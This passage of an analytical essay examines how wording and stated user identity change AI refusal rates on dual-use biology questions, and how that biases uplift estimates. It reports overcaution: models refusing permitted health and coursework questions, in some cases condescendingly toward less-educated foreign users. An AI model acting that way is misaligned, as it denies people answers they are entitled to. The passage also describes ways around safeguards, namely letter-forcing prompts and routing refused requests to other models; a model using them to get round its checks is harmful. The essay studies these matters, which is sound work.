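The 20-point gap between wordings produces a 12-point gap between the groups. If the groups differ only in how often they use each wording, the group gap equals the wording gap multiplied by the difference in their shares of lay wording, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With the same shares, the 8- to 19-point wording gaps that older models showed on SORRY-Bench would produce gaps of about 5 to 11 points between the groups.

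The real shares are unknown. A company's logs record how people word their requests but seldom show who is an expert, and the studies of wording described so far used test prompts instead of real users' messages. The shares may be closer than one would guess, because experts are lay people outside their own field. A virologist with a question about paint solvents may word it much as a schoolteacher would.

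### When the groups ask about different topics

Differences in what the groups ask about can even reverse the sign of the group gap. Suppose that another invented system refuses 25% of lay-worded and 5% of expert-worded requests on everyday topics, and 65% and 45% on research topics. The wording gap is 20 points on both. The groups use lay wording as often as before, but 90% of lay people's requests are about everyday topics, while 60% of experts' requests are about research:

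| | Refusal rate for lay people | Refusal rate for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday topics | 21% | 9% |
| Research topics | 61% | 49% |
| All requests | 25% | 33% |

The system refuses lay people more often than experts on each topic, but it refuses experts more often overall because they ask mostly about the topic with the higher refusal rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Premise 3 is about people who want the same thing, so only the first two rows test it. A biologist who complains of constant refusals is describing the bottom row. That complaint can be entirely justified even if premise 3 is true.

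### Implied skill in BioTIER

SecureBio's researchers rated how much skill each question in their BioTIER test implies the asker has, so the test could in principle show whether models treat apparent novices and experts differently. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides the 542 questions into 149 dual-use ones, 249 that models should refuse for nearly everyone, and 144 harmless ones.

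The researchers sent each question ten times to each of 52 models, as a single message with no follow-up. When no filter stopped the request, three smaller models voted on whether the response contained the substance of the answer. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and general information in place of the substance counted as a refusal. The three were unanimous about 96% of the time.

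On the 398 questions that models should decline for the general public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The subject made a large difference. In one high-risk theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 questions more often than they should have. One of them was GPT-5.5, which refused about two-thirds of the 398 questions in the same run.

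Two of Google's Gemini models rated each question's implied skill on a five-level scale from novice to expert innovator. They also rated its detail, its creativity and how practical or conceptual it was. To see what the models disagree about, Marshall and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis. Each model has a profile of 542 refusal rates, one per question, and the analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the differences between profiles. The first pattern, with 61% of the variation, is simply how often a model refuses. The second, with 10%, separates models that refuse different kinds of question. Every question has a weight on this second pattern, and the researchers correlated the weights with the questions' characteristics:

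| Characteristic of the question | Correlation (*r*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Practical or conceptual | +0.36 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Creativity | −0.11 | 0.011 |
| Detail | −0.09 | 0.046 |
| Implied skill | −0.06 | 0.156 |
| Length | +0.01 | 0.774 |

The clearest difference is that Anthropic's models refuse both conceptual and practical questions more often than other companies' models do. Implied skill has no detectable relationship with the pattern. With 542 questions, the 95% interval for its correlation is about −0.14 to +0.02, so skill accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in the weights, compared with 13% for practicality.

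The analysis can't show whether models refuse novices and experts at the same rate. A standard principal component analysis begins by subtracting each question's average refusal rate across all the models. If all 52 models refused novice-sounding questions 20 points more often than expert-sounding ones, the subtraction would remove the whole effect. The correlation therefore shows only whether models differ from one another in how they respond to skill.

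A direct test would correlate each question's average refusal rate across the 52 models with its skill rating. Marshall and colleagues have the data for this test but do not report one. The three sets would need separate analysis because the harmless questions are generally shorter and more conceptual than the others. Even then, the test would not isolate the effect of vocabulary, because questions that imply great skill are usually requests for something harder. The question writers also varied the tone from academic to casual, which is closer to register, but the paper does not report refusal rates by tone.

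The harmless questions give rougher evidence about who is refused. Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model on these questions, refused 33 of the 144 in at least seven of ten attempts. Of those 33, 23 were among the 60 questions that the researchers deliberately wrote close to dangerous subjects, such as pathogen evolution and the history of biological weapons. The other ten came from the remaining 84 questions and covered specialist subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology. None came from the six questions about symptoms, vaccines and treatments, which are the closest to what a patient would ask. This model's needless refusals therefore seem to affect mainly students and professionals. However, six questions are very few, and specialists with doctorates wrote all of them, so the wording may not be much like a patient's.

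### Refusal by stated education

Researchers can also hold the question fixed and change the person. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 of them from science exams and the rest about common misconceptions. One biography introduced a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston and another a Texan with little schooling. Two more, in imperfect English, introduced an astrophysicist from Mumbai and a man from a Russian village. The researchers counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the answers:

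| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Low education alone did not raise refusals. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, refused the less-educated American slightly less often than it refused the neuroscientist. Its refusal rate tripled only when the less-educated user also had a foreign background and imperfect English. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused the less-educated foreigner no more often than a user with no biography.

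In a follow-up, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian. With the less educated biography, Claude's accuracy on the science questions fell from 94.1% to 91.7% for the American and from 94.8% to 69.3% for the Iranian. Declined questions count as incorrect, so refusals probably make up part of that 25-point drop, but the paper does not separate them from wrong answers. Llama 3's science accuracy fell from 88.7% with no biography to between 66% and 77% with any of the four, including the educated ones, so a small model can do worse merely because the prompt contains a biography.

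In one reply, Claude gave as its reason for refusing that the terminology was "quite technical and specific" and seemed to lie outside the user's life experience. This bears on premise 3, because if current systems refused for the same reason, learning the expert vocabulary would not help a lay person whose background the system already knew. Claude also refused to answer less-educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including anatomy, women's health and drugs. It would not tell them, for example, on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered this correctly for everyone else.

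These biographies are close to caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that systems that remember earlier conversations could form a similar picture of the user without an introduction. The models in the study are also more than two years old, and the one that reacted to the biographies has been followed by many newer ones.

Later work on personas (descriptions of a person that researchers add to a prompt) has found large differences in refusals, though not on chemistry or biology questions from lay people. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) estimated how much the persona, task, phrasing and model each contributed to false refusals, using open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The choice of model mattered most. Phrasing had a smaller but statistically significant effect. The "Black" persona multiplied the odds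 of refusal by about 14 relative to the baseline (coefficient 2.62), and the "White" persona by about 9 (coefficient 2.18). Since both effects are large, mentioning race at all may have mattered more than which race was mentioned.

In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models filled in a survey about abortion stigma while playing invented respondents. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in three tries for 61.2% of respondents who had not finished high school, 34.8% of those who had finished high school but gone no further, and 4.2% of those with some college education. No other model refused to play any respondent. Refusing to imitate someone on a contentious subject is different from refusing to answer that person's question. The less-educated respondents whom Llama refused to play also tended to be younger and more religious, so education may not be the cause.

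These findings are reasonable evidence that some models answer differently depending on who the user seems to be, apart from how the question is worded. They are weak evidence for premise 3, because the effect appears in one model at a time, and in the study closest to the subject it appeared only for users with both little schooling and a foreign background.

### What a refused lay user loses

If premise 3 is right, an obvious complaint is that lay users are treated unfairly. A specialist's vocabulary takes years of education to acquire, so a system that answers expert wording more readily gives more help to people who already have advantages. Poole-Dayan and colleagues make a similar complaint about refusals and wrong answers, which in their results most affected the people who may depend on such tools most and are least able to check them.

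Biologists have complained too. After Fable 5's launch, an anonymous biologist objected in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux, that the model's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist added that a history of interest in biology would plausibly be enough to get every query refused. The post gives no counts. Anthropic's August revision targeted these everyday questions.

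One reply is that a refused lay user often loses little, because lay questions tend to have answers in textbooks, on health websites or from a pharmacist. SecureBio also found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question in BioTIER, so a person refused by one model can usually get the answer from another. A specialist with an unusual research problem may have no other source of help.

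The reply can be illustrated by counting only the refusals that leave someone without an answer. In the first invented example, the system refused 26% of lay people's requests and 14% of experts'. Suppose lay people can find the answer elsewhere nine times out of ten, and experts half the time. Experts then end up with no answer to 7% of their requests (0.14 × 0.5) and lay people to 2.6% of theirs (0.26 × 0.1), even though the system refuses experts about half as often.

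The reply depends on those assumed fractions, and there are reasons to doubt the first. Someone who doesn't know the technical term for a problem will find it harder to search for, and may take a refusal to mean that the question was improper, especially if the refusal is condescending. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less-educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. The evidence that other models will answer is also weaker than it looks. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly university biology, so they are little guide to how models would answer a parent who asks whether two medicines are safe together. The reply seems right for simple curiosity but too confident for health questions.

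People with harmful intentions can switch models as easily as anyone else. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should decline for the public. Trying five more models raised the total only to 388.

### Permission by identity

Verified access lets people see dual-use answers based on who they are, whatever vocabulary they use. In Wybitul's 2025 proposal, a company first divides sensitive knowledge into categories by topic and risk, and decides what verification each requires. In the proposal's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier then checks which category the model's answer falls into. If the user lacks the required verification, the system can refuse and state what is needed. In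 borderline cases, it can answer and keep a more detailed record.

Wybitul argues that asking users for proof reduces over-refusal with almost no downside, provided the company asks only where it would otherwise have refused. A legitimate user can still accept the refusal or can complete the check, which he estimates would cost under $2 per person for identity services. Extending the scheme to questions that models currently answer would inconvenience users who now get answers without a check. He estimates that requiring proof for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of all queries. That is an average over all users, and the share would be far higher for a microbiologist.

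*Know Your Scientist* (2026) applies a similar idea, modeled on banks' customer checks, to AI tools that design proteins. It rejects keyword filters and content-based restrictions as the main safeguard, arguing that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. Instead, research institutions would take responsibility for vetting their own scientists and would vouch for them. One further layer would compare the tools' output with known sequences, and another would monitor use for suspicious patterns.

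OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to run such programmes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions most clearly. Only organisations are eligible. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The terms also cover controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person in charge of them. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities if someone uses its access in breach of the terms, unless it is a public body that the law prevents from doing so. Access to GPT-Rosalind, which is among the company's most capable models for biology, requires a separate application.

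OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program accepts only select institutions that already have a service agreement, and they apply through their account representative. The program's models give approved customers more detail on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with weapons.

Anthropic separates cheaper access from less restricted access. In August 2026, its *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to laboratories whose principal investigator works at an academic or nonprofit institution. Meeting that requirement does not give a laboratory access to dual-use answers, and biologists and chemists on the plan still have to use the Opus models for their research. Life-science professionals can get less restricted access, using the Mythos models, through a programme that Anthropic is developing with the US government. This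 is apparently what the company now calls its Life Sciences Verification Program, which had enrolled its first participants by late August.

| Programme | Who can qualify | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a suitable research purpose | Independent researchers, and laboratories too small to meet the terms |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | Everyone without such an agreement |
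| Anthropic, team plan for scientists | Academic and nonprofit principal investigators, and their laboratories | Company scientists, and students with no participating laboratory |
| Anthropic, Mythos access for life sciences | Life-science professionals whom the programme accepts | Anyone outside the profession |

Wybitul notes that some countries do not issue the certificates a company might ask for, which would shut out legitimate researchers there unless the company approved them manually. He also warns that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

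None of these programmes helps the lay user in the fairness complaint, who has no institution to vouch for them. Verification may even widen the gap in refusal rates between experts and lay people. Suppose half the experts in the first invented example gain verified access, and the system then refuses only 2% of requests from those verified experts. The average for all experts falls from 14% to 8% (0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 2%), while lay people stay at 26%, so the gap grows from 12 points to 18. Verification may be a better reason for a gap than vocabulary, since an institution's endorsement is harder to fake than a technical term. But lay people with harmless questions will still depend on how accurately the classifier classifies their requests.

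Wording also still has some effect on experts, because the system decides whether a question is restricted before it asks for proof. A classifier that reacts to technical language would send more specialists to be verified, while one that misses it would let some unverified people through.

An institution can confirm a person's identity more easily than their intent. Marshall and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of verified access, along with shared credentials, impersonation and uneven oversight across institutions. Misuse of a verified account could be worse than misuse of an unverified one, because the model would give the user detailed answers however they worded their questions.

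## What wording does to estimates of uplift

Premise 4 of the keyword argument is that novices have the most to gain from a model, so a difference in refusals between lay and expert wording distorts estimates of uplift. Calculating the distortion is simple, but finding out which refusals an estimate includes and whose wording led to them is harder.

### Uplift with and without refusals

Full uplift is what a person gains from a model that always answers. Deployed uplift is what the same person gains from the system that a company actually offers, which refuses some requests. If people who get a refusal then do as well as they would have done without the model,

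deployed uplift = full uplift × (1 − refusal rate)

In an invented example, a novice and an expert attempt the same task:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a model | 5% | 40% |
| Success with a model that always answers | 15% | 43% |
| Full uplift | 10 points | 3 points |
| Refusal rate | 60% | 20% |
| Deployed uplift | 4 points | 2.4 points |

The novice's full uplift is more than three times the expert's, but the system refuses the novice more often, so the novice's deployed uplift is less than twice the expert's.

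Suppose the whole difference in refusals comes from wording. A researcher who measured refusals with expert questions and applied the result to novices would estimate the novice's deployed uplift at 8 points, double the true figure. The error equals the difference in refusal rates multiplied by the full uplift, here 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. For this novice, the gaps of 8 to 19 percentage points that older models showed on SORRY-Bench would produce errors of only 0.8 to 1.9 points.

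In a very strict system, a small gap in refusal rates between lay and expert wording can still make a large proportional difference to uplift. If a system refuses 95% of lay requests and 90% of expert ones, the 5-point gap doubles the novice's deployed uplift, from 0.5 points with lay wording to 1 point with expert wording.

The formula also treats the task as a single request, but a long project takes many. Suppose the task needs ten separate answers and the system decides on each one independently. The chance of getting all ten is about 11% at a refusal rate of 20%, and about 0.01% at 60%. If any one of the ten answers would be enough, the chance of success is over 99% at either rate. The same difference in refusal rates between wordings could therefore decide the outcome of one task and hardly affect another. In practice, a system that refuses one question on a subject will tend to refuse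 the next, so both results will be closer to those for a single request.

### What people do after a refusal

The formula assumes that people who get a refusal carry on with other resources. The same novice would get quite different results by doing something else:

| What the novice does after a refusal | Overall success rate | Deployed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons the task | 6% | 1 point |
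| Carries on with the internet alone | 9% | 4 points |
| Learns the vocabulary and asks again in expert wording | 13% | 8 points |
| Gets the answer from an equally good model | 15% | 10 points |

The third row assumes that the system still refuses 20% of the requests after the novice has tried both wordings. How long the wording gap matters depends on how quickly novices can learn the vocabulary, which none of the refusal studies measured.

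In the last row, the novice reaches 15%, but the refusing system contributes nothing to that result under any wording, because the novice would have reached 15% with an equally good model that is freely available. Wording affects a system's own uplift most when the system is well ahead of the alternatives.

There is little real evidence about what people choose when filters block their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases in which scientists ran into its biology filters. In the first, a platform gave life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve covert access to American models. Its developer added a mechanism that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. In the second, a researcher studying how avian influenza adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used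 only two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

One group found another source, and one person settled for a weaker one. These cases don't show how common each response is, because a report on persistent misuse would be unlikely to include people who gave up after a single refusal. The cases also involve working scientists, who probably know more about the alternatives than a novice would.

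### Tests with almost no refusals

Many multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows about dangerous subjects. One, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 questions written by experts, including 1,273 on biosecurity and 408 on chemistry. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared how two small open models responded to these questions with and without the answer options.

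To make the open versions, the researchers removed the four options and reworded any question that depended on them. They gave each model every open question eight or ten times. Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 10% of its attempts and Qwen3-8B in about 1%. When the options were present and the model had to reply with a letter, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open attempts. Llama also chose the correct option for those questions about as often as for questions it never refused.

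The instruction to reply with a single letter was the main cause of the drop in refusals. The researchers tested 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. With the options but no instructions, the probability that Llama would begin its reply with the typical first word of a refusal was about 0.5. Telling the model that the question was multiple choice left this probability at 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the instruction to give only a letter cut it to about 0.05.

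Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. (Attention heads pass information between the words in a prompt.) In Llama, the probability of a refusal's first word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. Disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing in Llama, but Qwen showed no comparable change. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

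A WMDP score is therefore evidence of a model's knowledge, but it gives little evidence of what the model would tell a user. A wording gap can't bias the score through refusals, because the test produces almost none in either register. Wording could still affect how much of its knowledge a model shows on the test. In Saadi and Wang's experiments, models could often identify what a drug treats from its common name, but rarely from its systematic name. A test written for experts might therefore miss knowledge that a lay question would bring out. The opposite is also possible, because an expert question can contain details that a novice wouldn't know to include.

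Developers can also measure a model's capabilities by testing a version that refuses less, which makes sense when they want to know the most the model could contribute. Anthropic did this when it scored the less restricted Mythos 5.2 on protein design. Such results are better evidence of full uplift than of deployed uplift, and a wording gap in the public version doesn't affect them.

### Refusal rates from expert-written questions

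To convert full uplift into deployed uplift using a benchmark's refusal rate, a researcher would need a benchmark that measures how often a system refuses novices who ask in their own words. Neither BioTIER nor *RefusalBench* measures this, because specialists wrote BioTIER and *RefusalBench* uses specialist language throughout.

If lay wording draws more refusals, borrowing the rate overestimates uplift, as in the first example, where the estimate is 8 points instead of 4. It underestimates uplift if technical terms draw more refusals. With the two refusal rates in the example swapped, the researcher would calculate 4 points instead of 8.

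The borrowed rate could also be wrong simply because novices ask about different subjects.

### A trial on computer-based tasks

Trials with real novices avoid the need to guess what they would ask. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on work that they could do at a computer. (This is a different team from the one led by another Zhang that studied trigger words.)

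The study had 57 participants. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with access to models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, either with models or without. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. The models dated from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

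Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was actually about three and a half times as high. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. Models gave no benefit on one of the eight sets of tasks, for which both groups had received the key research paper. The group with models scored 53.4% on that set, and the group without scored 58.2%.

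Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards failed to "meaningfully impede" novices. They base this on the finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This figure is weak evidence about how often the models refused. It comes from a language model's labels of participants' own notes. After each task, the researchers asked participants when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not whether it had refused. Someone who got a refusal, tried again and succeeded might not have mentioned it.

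Two other details in the paper add to the doubt. A separate label, "LLM refusal", appears for 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without. People without a model can't have been refused by one, so the label is not a reliable count of refusals. The percentages also fit groups of 77 with models and 68 without, but only 57 people took part, so the 89.6% is probably 69 of 77 combinations of a person and a set of tasks rather than a share of individuals.

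The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than the notes. Participants used models that had safeguards, so the rise of about 12 points already reflects any refusals. It directly measures the uplift from these models as deployed, for these people and tasks, but not how much larger the uplift would have been without refusals.

The researchers' tool logged nearly all the prompts, but the paper does not analyse their vocabulary. It counts technical terms only in participants' write-ups, which are weak evidence of what they typed to the models. According to the labels, 80.5% asked a model directly for the answer, a category that includes pasting in the question. Many of these questions were specialist test items, so novices who pasted them in used expert wording. If lay wording draws more refusals, the trial would overstate uplift for novices who have to describe the problem themselves.

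Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have been better than most novices at getting answers, whatever wording they started with.

Refusals also affected the paper's comparison between novices and models working alone. On the virology task where novices had the key paper, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so the models' average understates what they knew.

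### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with practical work. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and were randomly assigned to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

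The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed them. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it around success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

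The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Even this fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through each task, including when they didn't finish.

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, though their trained refusals may have remained, so the results are closer to full uplift than to deployed uplift. The researchers recorded the chat logs, but their main results do not give a refusal rate or compare lay prompts with technical ones. They report that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct answers on assembling DNA, where the models often produced wrong sequences. A more permissive system wouldn't necessarily fix the problems they describe, which were wrong answers and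 novices' difficulty in getting useful ones.

The effect of wording might be small compared with the uncertainty in a trial like the cell-growing one. The 13.5-percentage-point difference in that trial has an approximate 95% interval from −2 to +29 points. If a deployed system refused lay wording 19 points more often than expert wording, the largest gap in the original SORRY-Bench results, the effect on deployed uplift would be about 2.6 points (0.19 × 13.5). A trial would need around 5,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. This example only illustrates scale, because few systems would refuse ordinary questions about growing cells in either wording.

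Measuring the wording gap separately would be much cheaper. The participants received broad objectives and no protocols, so they had to work out what to ask. Their logged prompts should be a good sample of how novices describe laboratory problems, although the objectives contained some technical terms. Researchers could send those prompts and expert versions of the same requests to current systems with safeguards on, then count the refusals. That would replace the invented 60% and 20% with real rates, at least for the kinds of work in the trial.

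### When an estimate is too high, too low or unchanged

Suppose the aim is to estimate deployed uplift for novices who ask in their own words. The direction of the error depends on the method and on which wording draws more refusals:

| Method | Lay wording draws more refusals | Expert wording draws more refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Full uplift combined with refusal rates from expert-written questions | Too high | Too low |
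| Trial with safeguards on, in which novices paste in expert-written questions | Too high | Too low |
| Trial with safeguards on, in which novices use their own words | No error from wording | No error from wording |
| Test or trial with almost no refusals | Unchanged, as an estimate of full uplift | Unchanged, as an estimate of full uplift |

The third method correctly estimates uplift for novices as they are during the trial. For novices who later learn to write like specialists, the estimate will be too low if models refuse lay wording more often, and too high if they refuse expert wording more often.

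A result from the fourth method is too high if someone reads it as deployed uplift. This would be true even with no wording gap, because the deployed system refuses some requests in any wording. For the novice in the first example, reading 10 points of full uplift as deployed uplift gives an error of 6 points. Of these, 4 come from the wording gap and 2 from the 20% of requests that the system would refuse even in expert wording.

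### Whether novices have the most to gain

Neither trial tested the first half of premise 4, because neither gave models to experts. The experts in the computer-based study had only the internet, and the laboratory trial recruited only novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but their participants had so little experience that this result is almost no evidence about experts.

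Whether novices or experts gain more from a model probably depends on the task. When people can copy a model's answers, everyone who does so gets the same score, so those who started lowest gain the most. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while experts without models scored 32.5%. An expert who copied that model's answers would have gained about 17 points, and a novice who started lower would have gained more.

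In a laboratory, a person also has to judge the answer and carry it out. Hong and colleagues argue that people with domain knowledge can recognise errors, ask better-targeted questions and fit a model's suggestions into their work. They suggest this is one reason models have helped trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in their own study. If they are right, the estimate of 3 points for the expert's full uplift in the invented example could be far too low.

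Anthropic's misuse report raises a related concern about skilled users. The company built its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons. In two of its cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to catalogue venom components and redesign toxins. This work could have led to medicines or to harmful agents, and the classifier did not act on most of it because the work fell outside the classifier's main purpose. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

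Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Their cases show that a safeguard aimed at novices can leave skilled people with much of their full uplift. Some of that uplift is time saved, which a success rate doesn't measure. A specialist who could have written the grant application anyway would show no gain in success, but might finish it weeks earlier. The cases don't show that technical wording got the scientists answers, because nobody sent the same requests in everyday words.

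The harm from uplift also depends on how many people attempt the task and how much damage a success would do. In the first example, deployed uplift is 4 points for the novice and 2.4 for the expert. If equal numbers of each attempt the task, the expert's uplift adds more expected harm when an expert's success would do more than 1.7 times as much damage as a novice's (4 / 2.4). With full uplift, the threshold is 3.3 times (10 / 3), so refusing lay requests more often than expert ones makes experts a larger share of the remaining risk. If a hundred novices try for every expert, the threshold for deployed uplift rises to about 170 times.

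Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Approved users would get few refusals however they worded their requests, so their deployed uplift would be close to their full uplift. To estimate the risk from such a programme, researchers would need to measure how much models help experts, which neither novice trial did.
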